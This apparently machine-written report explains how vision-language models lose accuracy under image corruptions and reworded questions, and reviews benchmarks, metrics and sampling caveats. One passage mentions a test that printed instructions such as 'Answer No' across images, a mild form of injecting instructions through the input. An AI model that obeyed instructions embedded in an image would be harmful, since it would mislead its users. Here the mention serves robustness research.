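# Robustness of Vision-Language Models to Perturbed Inputs, and Why the Causes of Their Failures Are Hard to Identify

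## What are vision-language models, perturbations and causes of failure?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text and returns text, a score or a match between the two. Developers build VLMs into driving software, medical diagnosis and document processing. The standard tests for these models mostly use clean, good-quality images. In use, images can be blurred, foggy, compressed or crooked, and people word the same question in different ways. People usually cope with such changes, but VLMs sometimes fail, even when the change is tiny. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes when asked whether a picture of butterflies showed two monarchs. Shifting the picture two pixels to the left, a barely visible change, changed the answer to no. Rewording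 the question about the original picture also changed the answer to no.

### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose someone gives a vision-language model (VLM) a street photograph and asks what speed limit the sign shows. In most VLMs that write text, the photograph passes through a vision encoder, then a connector, then a language model.

The vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, usually after cutting it into small square patches. Each vector is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a patch, an image or a piece of text. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, each 14 pixels wide, which gives 4,096 vectors. The model then averages neighbouring vectors until a grid of 16 by 16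 remains. The language model receives these 256 vectors, called visual tokens, instead of the image. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, so a distant road sign 50 pixels across can fall into one, two or four squares, and a shift of a few pixels can change which squares those are.

The connector (also called a projector, adapter or merger) converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. In the notation of *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder maps an image $I$ to vectors $X = E_v(I)$, and the connector maps those to $Z = P(X)$, where each vector has the same length as the language model's own embeddings. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted vectors join the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. The language model produces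 its answer token by token, drawing on both the visual tokens and the words of the question.

Because a language model produces the answer, the answer can be fluent and plausible even when the visual tokens provide little information. A model's language prior is what it can guess from the text alone. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, illustrate this with a prompt containing the sentence "A seed grows into a tree" and an image for which the right answer was "leaf". Of eight answers they sampled from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, five were "seed".

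Vision-language models differ in design in ways that matter for robustness, because the same perturbation can affect two models differently. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that compresses each block of 2 by 2 visual vectors into one token, and extra routes that carry vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The original Qwen-VL resized every picture to 448 by 448 pixels, but, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) explains, later versions let the number of visual tokens vary with the size of the image. Enlarging a photograph therefore changes the length of the sequence that Qwen3-VL's language model has to process, but in a model with a fixed input size it changes only what the vectors contain.

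The parts also differ greatly in size and training. Most developers now train the encoder and language model together on mixed data, but *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) linked a 400-million-parameter encoder to a 743-billion-parameter language model by training only a 50-million-parameter connector. Some recent models have no separate vision encoder. *NeoMME* (2026) lists several that feed patches directly into the language model. Failures in these models cannot be cleanly attributed to either an encoder or a language model.

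### CLIP, which scores instead of writing

An older and simpler kind of VLM scores how well an image and a text match but does not generate text. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). It has one encoder for images and another for texts, and both map their inputs to embeddings in the same space. The score for an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$ is their cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

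Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each training step, they took a batch of $N$ pairs and adjusted both encoders so that the $N$ true pairings scored high and the $N^2 - N$ false ones scored low. Their batch size of 32,768 gave about a billion false pairings per step. A user can then classify a photograph without further training by embedding the category names as text and picking the name that scores highest with the photograph.

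When CLIP fails, it produces a wrong ranking, whereas a generative VLM produces a wrong sentence. The two kinds of model are still related: Gemma 3's encoder, SigLIP, comes from the same line of two-encoder models as CLIP, and the developers of Qwen2.5-VL first trained its vision encoder in CLIP's style.

### What counts as a perturbation

A perturbation is a change to an input that is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Formally, Zheng and Kurban require that the true answer $a^*$ to question $q$ about image $x$ also be the true answer to $q$ about the changed image $t(x)$. A corruption is an image perturbation that imitates ordinary damage of the kind that *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) traces to image capture, processing and transmission. A corruption's severity is the strength at which test designers apply it.

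*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) covers one of the widest ranges of image changes, with 49 types. It applies 42 of them at low, middle and high severity; the other seven, such as conversion to grey, are either on or off. The table's image settings come from this benchmark, and its last row comes from Rosenfeld and colleagues. For each family, the right-hand column gives a question that would break the condition.

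| Family | Everyday origin | Example, mild to strong | Question at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low light, transmission errors | Random variation, standard deviation 0.02 to 0.10 | Is the photograph grainy? |
| Blur | Camera moving or out of focus | Gaussian blur, radius 0.5 to 2.5 pixels | Is the background in focus? |
| Weather | Fog, frost, snow, rain | Fog, opacity 0.2 to 1.0 | Is it a clear day? |
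| Compression | Saving and sending files | JPEG quality 80 to 20 | What does the small print say? |
| Colour | Lighting, camera settings | Hue shift, 10 to 90 degrees | What colour is the car? |
| Geometry | Tilted camera, new viewpoint | Rotation, 5 to 30 degrees | What is in the top left corner? |
| Resampling | Software that resizes images | Shrinking to 0.75 to 0.15 of the size | How many birds are on the wire? |
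| Occlusion | Objects or dirt in the way | 5 to 25 per cent of the area hidden | Anything about the hidden part |
| Rewording | Different users | Ten paraphrases, or translation into 11 languages | Any question that loses a "not" on the way |

The condition matters because a robustness test counts a changed answer as a mistake. If the right answer has changed too, the test penalises the model for being right. Mirroring an image can easily cause this. If a photograph shows a cup to the left of a laptop, a horizontal flip puts the cup on the right, so the answer to "Is the cup to the left of the laptop?" changes from yes to no. After a vertical flip, which mirrors top and bottom, the answer depends on how the picture is viewed. Within the frame, the cup stays on the left and only above and below reverse, but a viewer who turns the upside-down picture upright finds the cup on the right. Both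 flips also affect questions about a person's left or right hand, because any mirror image swaps the hands.

Saxena and colleagues included both flips and scored the answers against the original key. The accuracy a model lost on flipped images may therefore come partly from real errors and partly from correct descriptions of a mirrored scene, and the two can't be separated using only the total loss.

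The ways around the problem are all laborious. In *SVQA-R1*, Wang and Ling (2025) flipped images horizontally for training and had GPT-4o rewrite each question and answer to match. Given a simple instruction, GPT-4o often just swapped "left" and "right" and produced contradictory pairs, so they had to tell it to check the result against the mirrored scene. Distances and relations such as "next to" did not need changing. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a language model to sort their questions into those that rotation can affect ("Is the ball on the left blue?") and those it should not ("Is there an elephant in the room?"). For occlusion, *CARETS* (2022) relied on hand-drawn boxes around objects and hid only parts of the image that were irrelevant to the question.

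Strong damage to an image can also make a wrong answer hard to interpret. Shrinking a photograph of a sign to 15 per cent of its size does not change what the sign says, but it may make the text unreadable to anyone. The answer key would still be correct, but a wrong answer would no longer be evidence that the model has a weakness people do not share.

Some researchers deliberately use edits that change the correct answer. *VisualFLIP* (2026) is a set of image pairs that differ by a minimal edit of this kind, for instance to a printed number, and a model fails if it keeps giving the old answer. A model that ignored pictures altogether would look perfectly stable under every blur and fog in the table, but this kind of test would expose it.

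### Ordinary damage and adversarial changes

The practice of testing with graded damage goes back to image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Earlier studies had tried blur or noise on them piecemeal. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made a standard out of it with ImageNet-C. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and applied 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) at five severities each. Fog hides more than a change of brightness does, so they divided a classifier's errors under each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network. For classifier $f$ and corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$:

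$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

Error on clean images fell from 43.5 per cent for AlexNet to 23.9 per cent for the newer ResNet-50, but the amount of error that corruption added hardly fell.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also drew the line between this kind of test and adversarial testing. An adversarial change is one that somebody has optimised to make a particular model fail. Write $y$ for the correct label of image $x$. Corruption robustness is then an average over damage $c$, weighted roughly by how often it occurs in the world:

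$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is a worst case over all changes $\delta$ to the pixels that stay within a small budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y)$$

Robustness to ordinary perturbations does not guarantee robustness to adversarial attacks, or vice versa. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites an earlier proof that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. This report covers ordinary damage to images and ordinary rewording of text. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested a borderline case by printing instructions such as "Answer No" across their pictures. The words were not optimised against a model, but natural damage such as fog would not add instructions to a picture, and they call this the least benign of their changes.

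Designers of VLM tests have adopted ImageNet-C's corruptions and graded severities. But ImageNet-C has only one task, which is to classify the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich could let researchers train on mirrored images because a mirrored toucan is still a toucan. A VLM may be asked any question, so whether a change is harmless depends on the question as well as the picture.

### Three meanings of "cause"

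In the speed sign example, suppose the photograph is foggy and heavily compressed, and the VLM answers 80 when the sign says 30. "What caused the error?" could mean which perturbation was responsible, what property this input shares with many others on which the model fails, or which component went wrong. All three questions can have true answers at once, and each needs a different method.

To find which perturbation caused a failure, a tester changes the image and holds everything else fixed. Starting from a clear photograph of the sign, the tester can add fog alone, compression alone, and both. If the model misreads only the version with both, neither is the cause by itself. Most tests don't make this comparison. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) apply 19 corruptions one at a time, keeping the question and answer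 options unchanged, so that they can trace a change in the answer to its source. They acknowledge that mixed corruptions may be closer to some real uses, but mixing them makes their effects harder to separate.

To find a property that failures share, a tester needs thousands of photographs, including ones the model read correctly, and looks for something more common among the failures, such as small signs or pictures taken at dusk. The automatic search for such groups is called slice discovery. A property it finds can accompany errors without causing them. For example, if fog causes the errors and most of the foggy photographs come from country roads, "rural scene" will look like a cause whether or not the model has trouble with rural scenes.

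The wrong answer "80" does not show which component of the model failed, because any of three failures could produce it. The vision encoder may have lost the digit. The encoder may have kept it, but the connector lost it in merging. Or the digit may have reached the language model, which still answered with a speed common on such roads. Telling these failures apart requires examining or altering the vectors between the stages. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), for example, compares the effect of corruption on a model's internal embeddings with its effect on the final response.

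The perturbation that triggers a failure is easily confused with the model component responsible for it. Saxena and colleagues found that changes which distort local spatial structure do more harm than many that look worse to the eye. They hypothesize, plausibly, that the reason lies in how vision encoders handle patches. However, they changed only the image and scored only the answer, so their experiments identify harmful perturbations but not the component responsible.

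## How much accuracy do perturbed images cost, and which changes do the most harm?

Most ordinary damage to an image reduces a VLM's accuracy only slightly, but a few kinds reduce it a great deal. The broadest evidence comes from VLM-RobustBench, which has 133 settings, counting each severity of an image change separately. Saxena and colleagues tested each model on all of them, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench mostly tests whether a model can perceive what is in an image, while MMMU-Pro has professional-level problems, from the sciences to the humanities, with ten options each. On MMBench, accuracy fell by three percentage points or less in about three quarters of the 1,197 combinations of model and setting, and by more than ten points in 58 of them.

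The study's preprint covers 11 open models from four families. Nine answer directly, and two reason at length first. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from five families, including the commercial GPT-5.4-mini. In its abstract, Saxena and colleagues report the same main losses as in the preprint, about 8 points for mild glass blur and up to 34 for the most harmful changes. The detailed figures below come from the preprint, and its averages are over the nine models that answer directly.

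### The largest losses

The basic measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on perturbed ones:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{perturbed}}$$

The nine models scored between 85 and 91 per cent on clean MMBench images. The table shows how many points each family lost under some of the most harmful changes. The figures are averages over three Qwen3-VL models, three InternVL3.5 models and two Molmo2 models, while those for Gemma 3 come from a single model. All rows except the last are for the highest severity.

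| Change | What it does | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | Enlarges the image by a factor of 6 | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion | Stretches it unevenly, like a rubber sheet | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur | Imitates zooming during the exposure | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Solarising | Inverts all but the darkest tones | 9.0 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
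| Pixelation | Replaces detail with coarse squares | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Shot noise | Imitates the grain of low light | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Downsampling | Shrinks it to 15 per cent of its size | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Glass blur, mildest | Displaces nearby pixels, like frosted glass | 7.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 10.7 |

Some changes that look drastic barely reduced accuracy. JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered it by 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. Darkening an image to a tenth of its brightness lowered it by 1.6 points on average. That average is in some doubt because the preprint's breakdown by family gives a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen models, but only about 3.1 per cent of their answers went from right to wrong, and the net loss can't exceed that share. The loss from darkening is small on any of these figures.

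Upsampling causes the largest loss, and the reason is unclear. Saxena and colleagues attribute the loss to interpolation artefacts, but they describe the procedure only as "interpolation" at scale factors of 1.5, 3 and 6. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, and Gemma 3 resizes its input to 896 by 896 pixels, so an enlarged photograph should reach its encoder looking almost like the original. Yet Gemma lost 32 points. The test software might have cropped each enlarged picture back to its original dimensions, which the published description does not rule out. At a factor of six, cropping would leave one thirty-sixth of the scene, which could explain the loss without any weakness in the model. The 34-point figure is therefore weak evidence about what happens when ordinary software enlarges an image.

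Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". The nine kinds of change they class as spatial or resampling account for 38 of the 58 losses above ten points on MMBench. In the results for individual models, upsampling and elastic distortion make up 27 of those 38, and zoom blur and pixelation make up nearly all the rest. Rotation, shearing and changes of perspective, which a tilted camera produces, contribute at most one. On this test the models were fragile when a change disturbed fine detail or rescaled the picture, but they coped fairly well when the whole picture was tilted by up to 30 degrees.

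### Flips and inverted colours

Of the seven on-off changes, stretching the contrast automatically, converting to grey and swapping the colour channels each lowered accuracy by about three points or less, and equalising the tones lowered it by 3.5. Mirroring an image from left to right lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, inverting its colours by 10.1, and flipping it vertically by 10.3. The vertical flip lowered accuracy more than all but three of the 42 graded changes did at their highest severity.

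Saxena and colleagues infer that VLMs have strong expectations about which way up a picture should be. That is plausible, but some of the answers marked wrong may correctly describe a mirrored scene. Colour inversion creates the same problem. A model that answers "cyan" for a red car in an inverted photograph has described the image correctly but is marked wrong.

Another reason for caution is that some of the changes may have altered the property that a question asks about. Averaged over all the changes, accuracy fell most on questions about image style, by 5.3 points, and an inverted or solarised photograph no longer has quite the style of the original. On MMMU-Pro, where fewer answers depend on colour or layout, inversion lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points and the vertical flip by 4.2. Measuring how much of the ten-point loss is real error would require scoring only the questions whose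 correct answers stay the same after the change, as Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to do for rotation.

### Does an image that looks worse cause more errors?

Mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, five times as much as near-total darkness did. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how bad an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. The evidence for the two parts of this claim differs in quality.

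The comparison between "low" glass blur and "high" darkening depends on severity labels that Saxena and colleagues assigned themselves. They ordered the settings for each kind of change from least to most visible, but they don't report measuring whether the low setting of one change looks as mild as the low setting of another. They also did not ask people to answer the questions using the damaged images. The contrast with glass blur would have been different if they had stopped darkening at half brightness or continued to complete black. The result is still useful in practice because an engineer who judges image quality by eye would probably reject the dark image and keep the blurred one.

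The other part concerns a single kind of damage as it gets stronger, where the labels matter less. Saxena and colleagues counted a violation whenever a weaker setting lowered a model's accuracy more than the next stronger one did. This happened in 30 per cent of cases on MMBench and 56 per cent on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no effect, three different losses in random order would produce a violation five times in six, so severity does matter on both tests. Many of the violations are probably noise, because most mild changes lower accuracy by less than a point, and a difference of one question is enough to reverse the order.

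Glass blur is a clearer exception, because the models lost less accuracy as its severity rose. From the mildest setting to the strongest, the Qwen models lost 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points, and the InternVL models lost 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1. The only setting the preprint lists for glass blur is the blur's width, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. A wider blur could smooth over the displaced pixels and leave the picture softer but less jumbled. If so, the "mild" images have the most disruption at the scale of a few pixels, which would explain why the models lost the most accuracy on them.

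Severity can also be set by its effect on the model. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies repairs to damaged visual tokens, raises the strength of each kind of damage until accuracy falls by 15 points on a trial sample of 200 questions. It then checks whether the loss matches that target on the full set, allowing for sampling error, and drops any family of questions on which the model did no better than chance with clean images. Of 57 combinations of model, damage and question set, 47 passed. In the other 10, the loss was too small even at the strongest setting tested. This method allows comparisons of how models fail under equal losses, but it can't show which damage is worst because it makes the losses equal by design. The strength needed to reach 15 points could still be compared with what cameras and networks actually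 do to images.

### How much of the image's value is lost

A drop of seven points means one thing if the image was worth 48 points to the model and another if it was worth seven. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every model with the image removed. The visual gain is the difference that having the clean image makes:

$$\mathrm{VG} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}$$

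Relative corruption error is the accuracy drop as a share of that gain:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{VG}} \times 100\%$$

At 0 per cent, the damage to the image has not lowered accuracy. At 100 per cent, the model does no better with the damaged image than with no image, and above that it does worse. The table gives this percentage for Qwen3-VL-4B, the smallest Qwen model, under the setting that lowered its accuracy most on each test.

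| Qwen3-VL-4B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| Accuracy with no image | 40.2 | 24.4 |
| Visual gain | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Largest accuracy drop | 26.3 | 7.4 |
| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

The plain accuracy drop is more than three times as large on MMBench as on MMMU-Pro. By relative corruption error, which divides the drop by visual gain, MMMU-Pro is worse, because the model lost all the benefit of the image there but kept almost half of it on MMBench. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), a test of VLMs on chemistry and mathematics, divides the drop by clean accuracy instead. For Qwen3-VL-4B that would give 30 per cent on MMBench and 23 per cent on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench would again look worse. But clean accuracy includes every question the model can answer from the text alone, and damage to the image can hardly affect those answers.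 Visual gain is therefore the better denominator for measuring how the damage affected the model's use of the image.

It is also a much smaller number, and on MMMU-Pro that is a serious problem. Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each question set to keep the work manageable, and they report sample sizes of 869 for MMBench and 532 for MMMU-Pro. The published scores don't quite fit these sizes. With 532 questions, 167 right answers make 31.4 per cent and 168 make 31.6, so no model could get the published score of 31.5. The MMMU-Pro scores do fit a sample of 324, where 102 right answers make 31.5 per cent. The MMBench scores fit a sample of 853, which is close enough to 869 to make no difference.

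If the MMMU-Pro sample had 324 questions, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 102 correctly with clean images, 79 with no image and 78 with the worst perturbation. The finding that a damaged image is worse than none therefore depends on a difference of one question. With 532 questions, the difference would still be only one or two.

How far chance can move an accuracy drop depends on how many answers change. Let $h$ be the share of questions that go from right to wrong, $g$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $n$ the number of questions. The drop is $h - g$, and because the same questions appear in both conditions its standard error is

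$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{h + g - (h-g)^2}{n}}$$

For Qwen3-VL-8B under mild glass blur on MMBench, about 10.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong and the net drop was 8.2 points, so about 2.4 per cent must have changed from wrong to right. That gives the drop a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95 per cent interval from roughly 6 to 11 points, so the loss is real. For a typical high-severity change on MMMU-Pro, 4.5 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong and 2.8 per cent from wrong to right. With 324 questions the standard error is 1.5 points, so a drop of less than about three points can't be distinguished from no drop.

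The visual gain is itself uncertain. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, it is 7.1 points, with a 95 per cent margin of about 3 points if the model got almost the same questions right with and without the image, and about 7 if the two sets of right answers overlapped only by chance. With the wider margin, the true gain could be close to zero, and dividing by it would be meaningless. Similar uncertainty affects another of the study's results. Averaged over all 133 settings, Qwen3-VL-4B had a relative corruption error of minus 6.8 per cent on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model hardly relies on the image there, but it amounts to an accuracy gain of half a point, or one to two questions. All 133 comparisons use the same clean run, so if that run happened to score a question or two low, nearly every kind of damage would seem to improve accuracy.

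*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how unreliable ratios of small losses can be. It compares the effect of blur on a small model, SmolVLM2-500M, and on a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 100 images on which both had answered correctly. Both lost three points, so the ratio of their losses is 1, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 5. The small model could therefore be unaffected by blur or five times as sensitive to it as the compressed Qwen model. Compared with the uncompressed Qwen model, which lost nothing, the ratio is infinite.

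On MMBench the gains are large, between 44 and 51 points for all nine models, and relative corruption error is much more reliable. Averaged over all settings, it ranges from 3.5 per cent for Qwen3-VL-30B to 7.7 per cent for InternVL3.5-4B.

### Do some models cope better than others?

Model families differ in how much accuracy they lose. At the highest severity, shot noise lowered the scores of InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 by more than twice as many points as those of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. Saxena and colleagues also counted severe failures, which are settings where a model lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. On MMBench, InternVL3.5-4B had 13 in 133 settings, while the 4B and 30B versions of Qwen3-VL had five each. Size doesn't explain these counts, since the 8B version of Qwen3-VL had seven, more than either the smaller or the larger version. Saxena and colleagues suggest that architecture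 plays a decisive role, but the families also differ in their training data, and one Gemma model can't represent a family.

The study's overall ranking is a weaker measure of robustness than it seems. Following Hendrycks and Dietterich, Saxena and colleagues divide each model's errors on damaged images by those of a reference model, here Gemma 3. Qwen3-VL-30B does best on MMBench, with 62.9 per cent as many errors as Gemma. But on clean images it already made only 63.3 per cent as many, with 9.3 errors per hundred questions compared with Gemma's 14.7. The ratio is almost the same with and without damage, so Qwen3-VL-30B's score reflects its greater accuracy and is little evidence of whether damage affects it less.

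A model that makes better use of images can also lose more when they are damaged. On MMMU-Pro, the visual gain rises from 7 to 11 to 17 points across the three sizes of Qwen3-VL, and the largest drop rises from 7 to 9 to about 14. The pattern is stronger in the two "thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. The 4B thinking version scores 43.5 per cent on clean images, compared with 31.5 for the version that answers directly, and its largest drop is 19.1 points, compared with 7.4. At 8B, the thinking version scores 50.0 per cent on clean images and the direct version 35.2, with largest drops of 23.1 and 9 points. The thinking versions' output is partly random, so their scores vary from run to run, though hardly by that much. Under almost any damage, the 4B thinking version still answers more questions correctly than the direct version. A small drop can therefore mean that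 a model made little use of the images even when they were clean.

### Damage that suits the setting

VLM-RobustBench gives fog and JPEG compression equal weight, even though fog is irrelevant to some users, such as hospitals. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepBench, a test that chooses image changes to suit the setting. A tester writes a short description of the setting, such as frontal X-rays of knees, and GPT-4o picks suitable changes from a fixed list. Koddenbrock and colleagues repeated each request ten times and kept the changes that GPT-4o picked in most of the runs. It chose clouds for satellite images and grid distortion for factory parts, and it never chose rain for medical scans. The choices followed every rule they had written about which changes should always or never appear in a given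 setting.

They tested CLIP and two similar models from Google, SigLIP and ALIGN. Because many users have no answer key for their own pictures, DeepBench also measures how often damage changes a model's answer, right or wrong. For a model $f$, an image $x$ and a change $c$ with random settings $\theta$, the label flip probability is

$$\mathrm{FP}(x) = P_\theta\big[f(c(x,\theta)) \neq f(x)\big]$$

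Across the three models and six settings, conditions with more flips had lower accuracy, with correlations between -0.79 and -1.00. Flips can therefore serve as a warning signal when the data is unlabelled.

CLIP made the fewest errors on damaged images in all six settings, but its lead varied widely. SigLIP made 9 per cent more errors than CLIP on pictures of traffic and more than three times as many on medical scans. ALIGN was the most accurate at reading facial expressions in clean photographs, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the photographs had slight noise. Noise had little effect on CLIP's accuracy on the same faces. A single robustness score averaged across settings would have hidden both results.

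The measures can also disagree about the same two models. On clean traffic pictures, ALIGN was right 86 per cent of the time and CLIP 74 per cent. On damaged ones, ALIGN made 5 per cent more errors than CLIP but changed its answers 9 per cent less often. Yet ALIGN came out ten times worse than CLIP on DeepBench's "relative corruption error", which divides the errors that damage adds to one model by the errors it adds to a reference model, here CLIP. VLM-RobustBench uses the same name for a different quantity. CLIP's accuracy on traffic pictures evidently hardly changed under some kinds of damage, so the divisor was tiny. A small visual gain causes the same problem on MMMU-Pro.

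DeepBench's choice of perturbations is only partly realistic, because GPT-4o can judge that rain is relevant to driving but DeepBench does not measure how often or how heavily it rains. The tasks are also easier than the settings suggest. The task that Koddenbrock and colleagues label medical diagnosis is to name the type of scan, such as a chest X-ray or a breast ultrasound, and the driving task is to sort cropped objects into cars, people, trams and trucks. The researchers note that they have not yet tested models that generate text, whose answers also depend on the wording of the prompt.

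### Commercial models and the case of noise

VLM-RobustBench found rotation fairly harmless. Scientific charts give the opposite result, and on some of the strongest commercial models of early 2026. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, had eight models describe line plots, bar charts and pie charts from research papers. GPT-4o compared each description with a checklist that experts had written and deducted penalties for errors, omissions and unclear wording. With a total penalty $P$ and $N$ items on the checklist, the score is

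$$\max\left(0,\ 100 - \frac{100\,P}{5N}\right)$$

so it measures the quality of a description and is not a percentage of right answers. GPT-5.2 fell from 91.6 on the original charts to 70.2 on rotated ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 90.2 to 72.0. All eight models lost between 15 and 22 points. The clean scores cover 250 charts and the others a subset of 100, which may shift these differences a little, but not enough to explain them. The models mostly left things out or attached the wrong labels. A chart depends on small text and on which mark lines up with which label, whereas a multiple-choice question about a photograph may need only the main object.

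Models that described the original charts better did not lose less when the charts were perturbed. GPT-5.2 gave the best descriptions of the originals but lost the most of the eight models when the charts were rotated. It also lost 13.8 points when it was given the full page of the paper instead of the chart alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6.4.

Noise lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by only 0.3 points and did not lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's at all. Other tests found larger losses. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which covers 14 models that handle sound as well as images and text, reports that noise lowered the accuracy of six proprietary models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, by an average of 11.6 points, about as much as the 11.3-point average for eight open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to gain accuracy under five other image changes, but the paper warns that its figures for some changes, including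 occlusion and brightness, understate the true loss.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports a more extreme result from yes-or-no questions about CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. Random pixel noise did more harm than motion blur or glass blur, and accuracy fell towards zero as the noise grew stronger. Qwen3-VL-8B was affected most. On MMBench, however, the same kind of noise is not among the five most harmful changes for that model at any severity.

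Differences in noise strength and task probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. Each study sets its own noise scale, and a level that leaves the lines of a chart legible may hide a small grey cube. The CLEVR results also depend on how the questions were framed. Models switched from "yes" to "no" more often as the noise grew, and accuracy fell towards zero. Guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions would leave accuracy near 50 per cent, so the fall suggests that the right answer was nearly always "yes". A model that answers "no" whenever it can't make out the object would score zero on such questions, but would appear perfectly robust if the right answer were always "no".

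## What happens when the wording changes, or several inputs change at once?

A VLM can also fail when the image is unperturbed and only the wording changes. In the tests below, rewording lowered accuracy by 0 to 80 percentage points. No loss isn't always a good sign, because a model that doesn't use the text is unaffected by changes to it.

### How testers reword a question and check its meaning

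Changes to text range from typing errors to completely new sentences. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gives examples for a simulated robot that has to pick up a black bowl from between a plate and a ramekin (a small dish) and put it on the plate. One version of the instruction uses synonyms, such as "retrieve" for "pick up". Another is restructured to end "its new spot is on the plate", and a third misspells "ramekin" as "ramekn". Other studies list the possible answers in a different order, or use a logically equivalent description, such as "the truck is to the right of the car" for "the car is to the left of the truck".

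*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to write ten candidate paraphrases for each task and type of rewording, then applied two filters to check that the correct answer stayed the same. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each candidate meant the same as the original, and the candidate's embedding had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.55 with the original's. The similarity filter is weak by itself, because swapping "left" for "right" in a long sentence may barely change the embedding. The check therefore depends mostly on the judge, and language models make mistakes about meaning. In *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a test of paraphrase detection, the best prompt had an average error of 20.9 per cent, and putting a verb in the passive was sometimes enough to mislead Llama 3. Newer judges are probably better, but part of any drop in performance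 blamed on rewording may come from paraphrases that changed the task.

### Left and right on a table

Logically equivalent descriptions avoid the need for a judge. If a blender is to the left of a cupcake in a picture, the cupcake is to the right of the blender. In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) used such descriptions to build a test called TableTest. They rendered every possible pair of 64 objects side by side on a table, in both orders, which gave 4,032 images. They tested three open models, InstructBLIP ("BLIP" below), Idefics2 and Llama 3.2, each of which could name at least 96 per cent of the objects when they appeared alone.

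The table shows the average accuracy of the three models on four versions of one question. A is the object on the left.

| Question | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is A to the left of or to the right of B? | Left | 89% |
| Is A to the right of or to the left of B? | Left | 66% |
| Is B to the left of or to the right of A? | Right | 70% |
| Is B to the right of or to the left of A? | Right | 88% |

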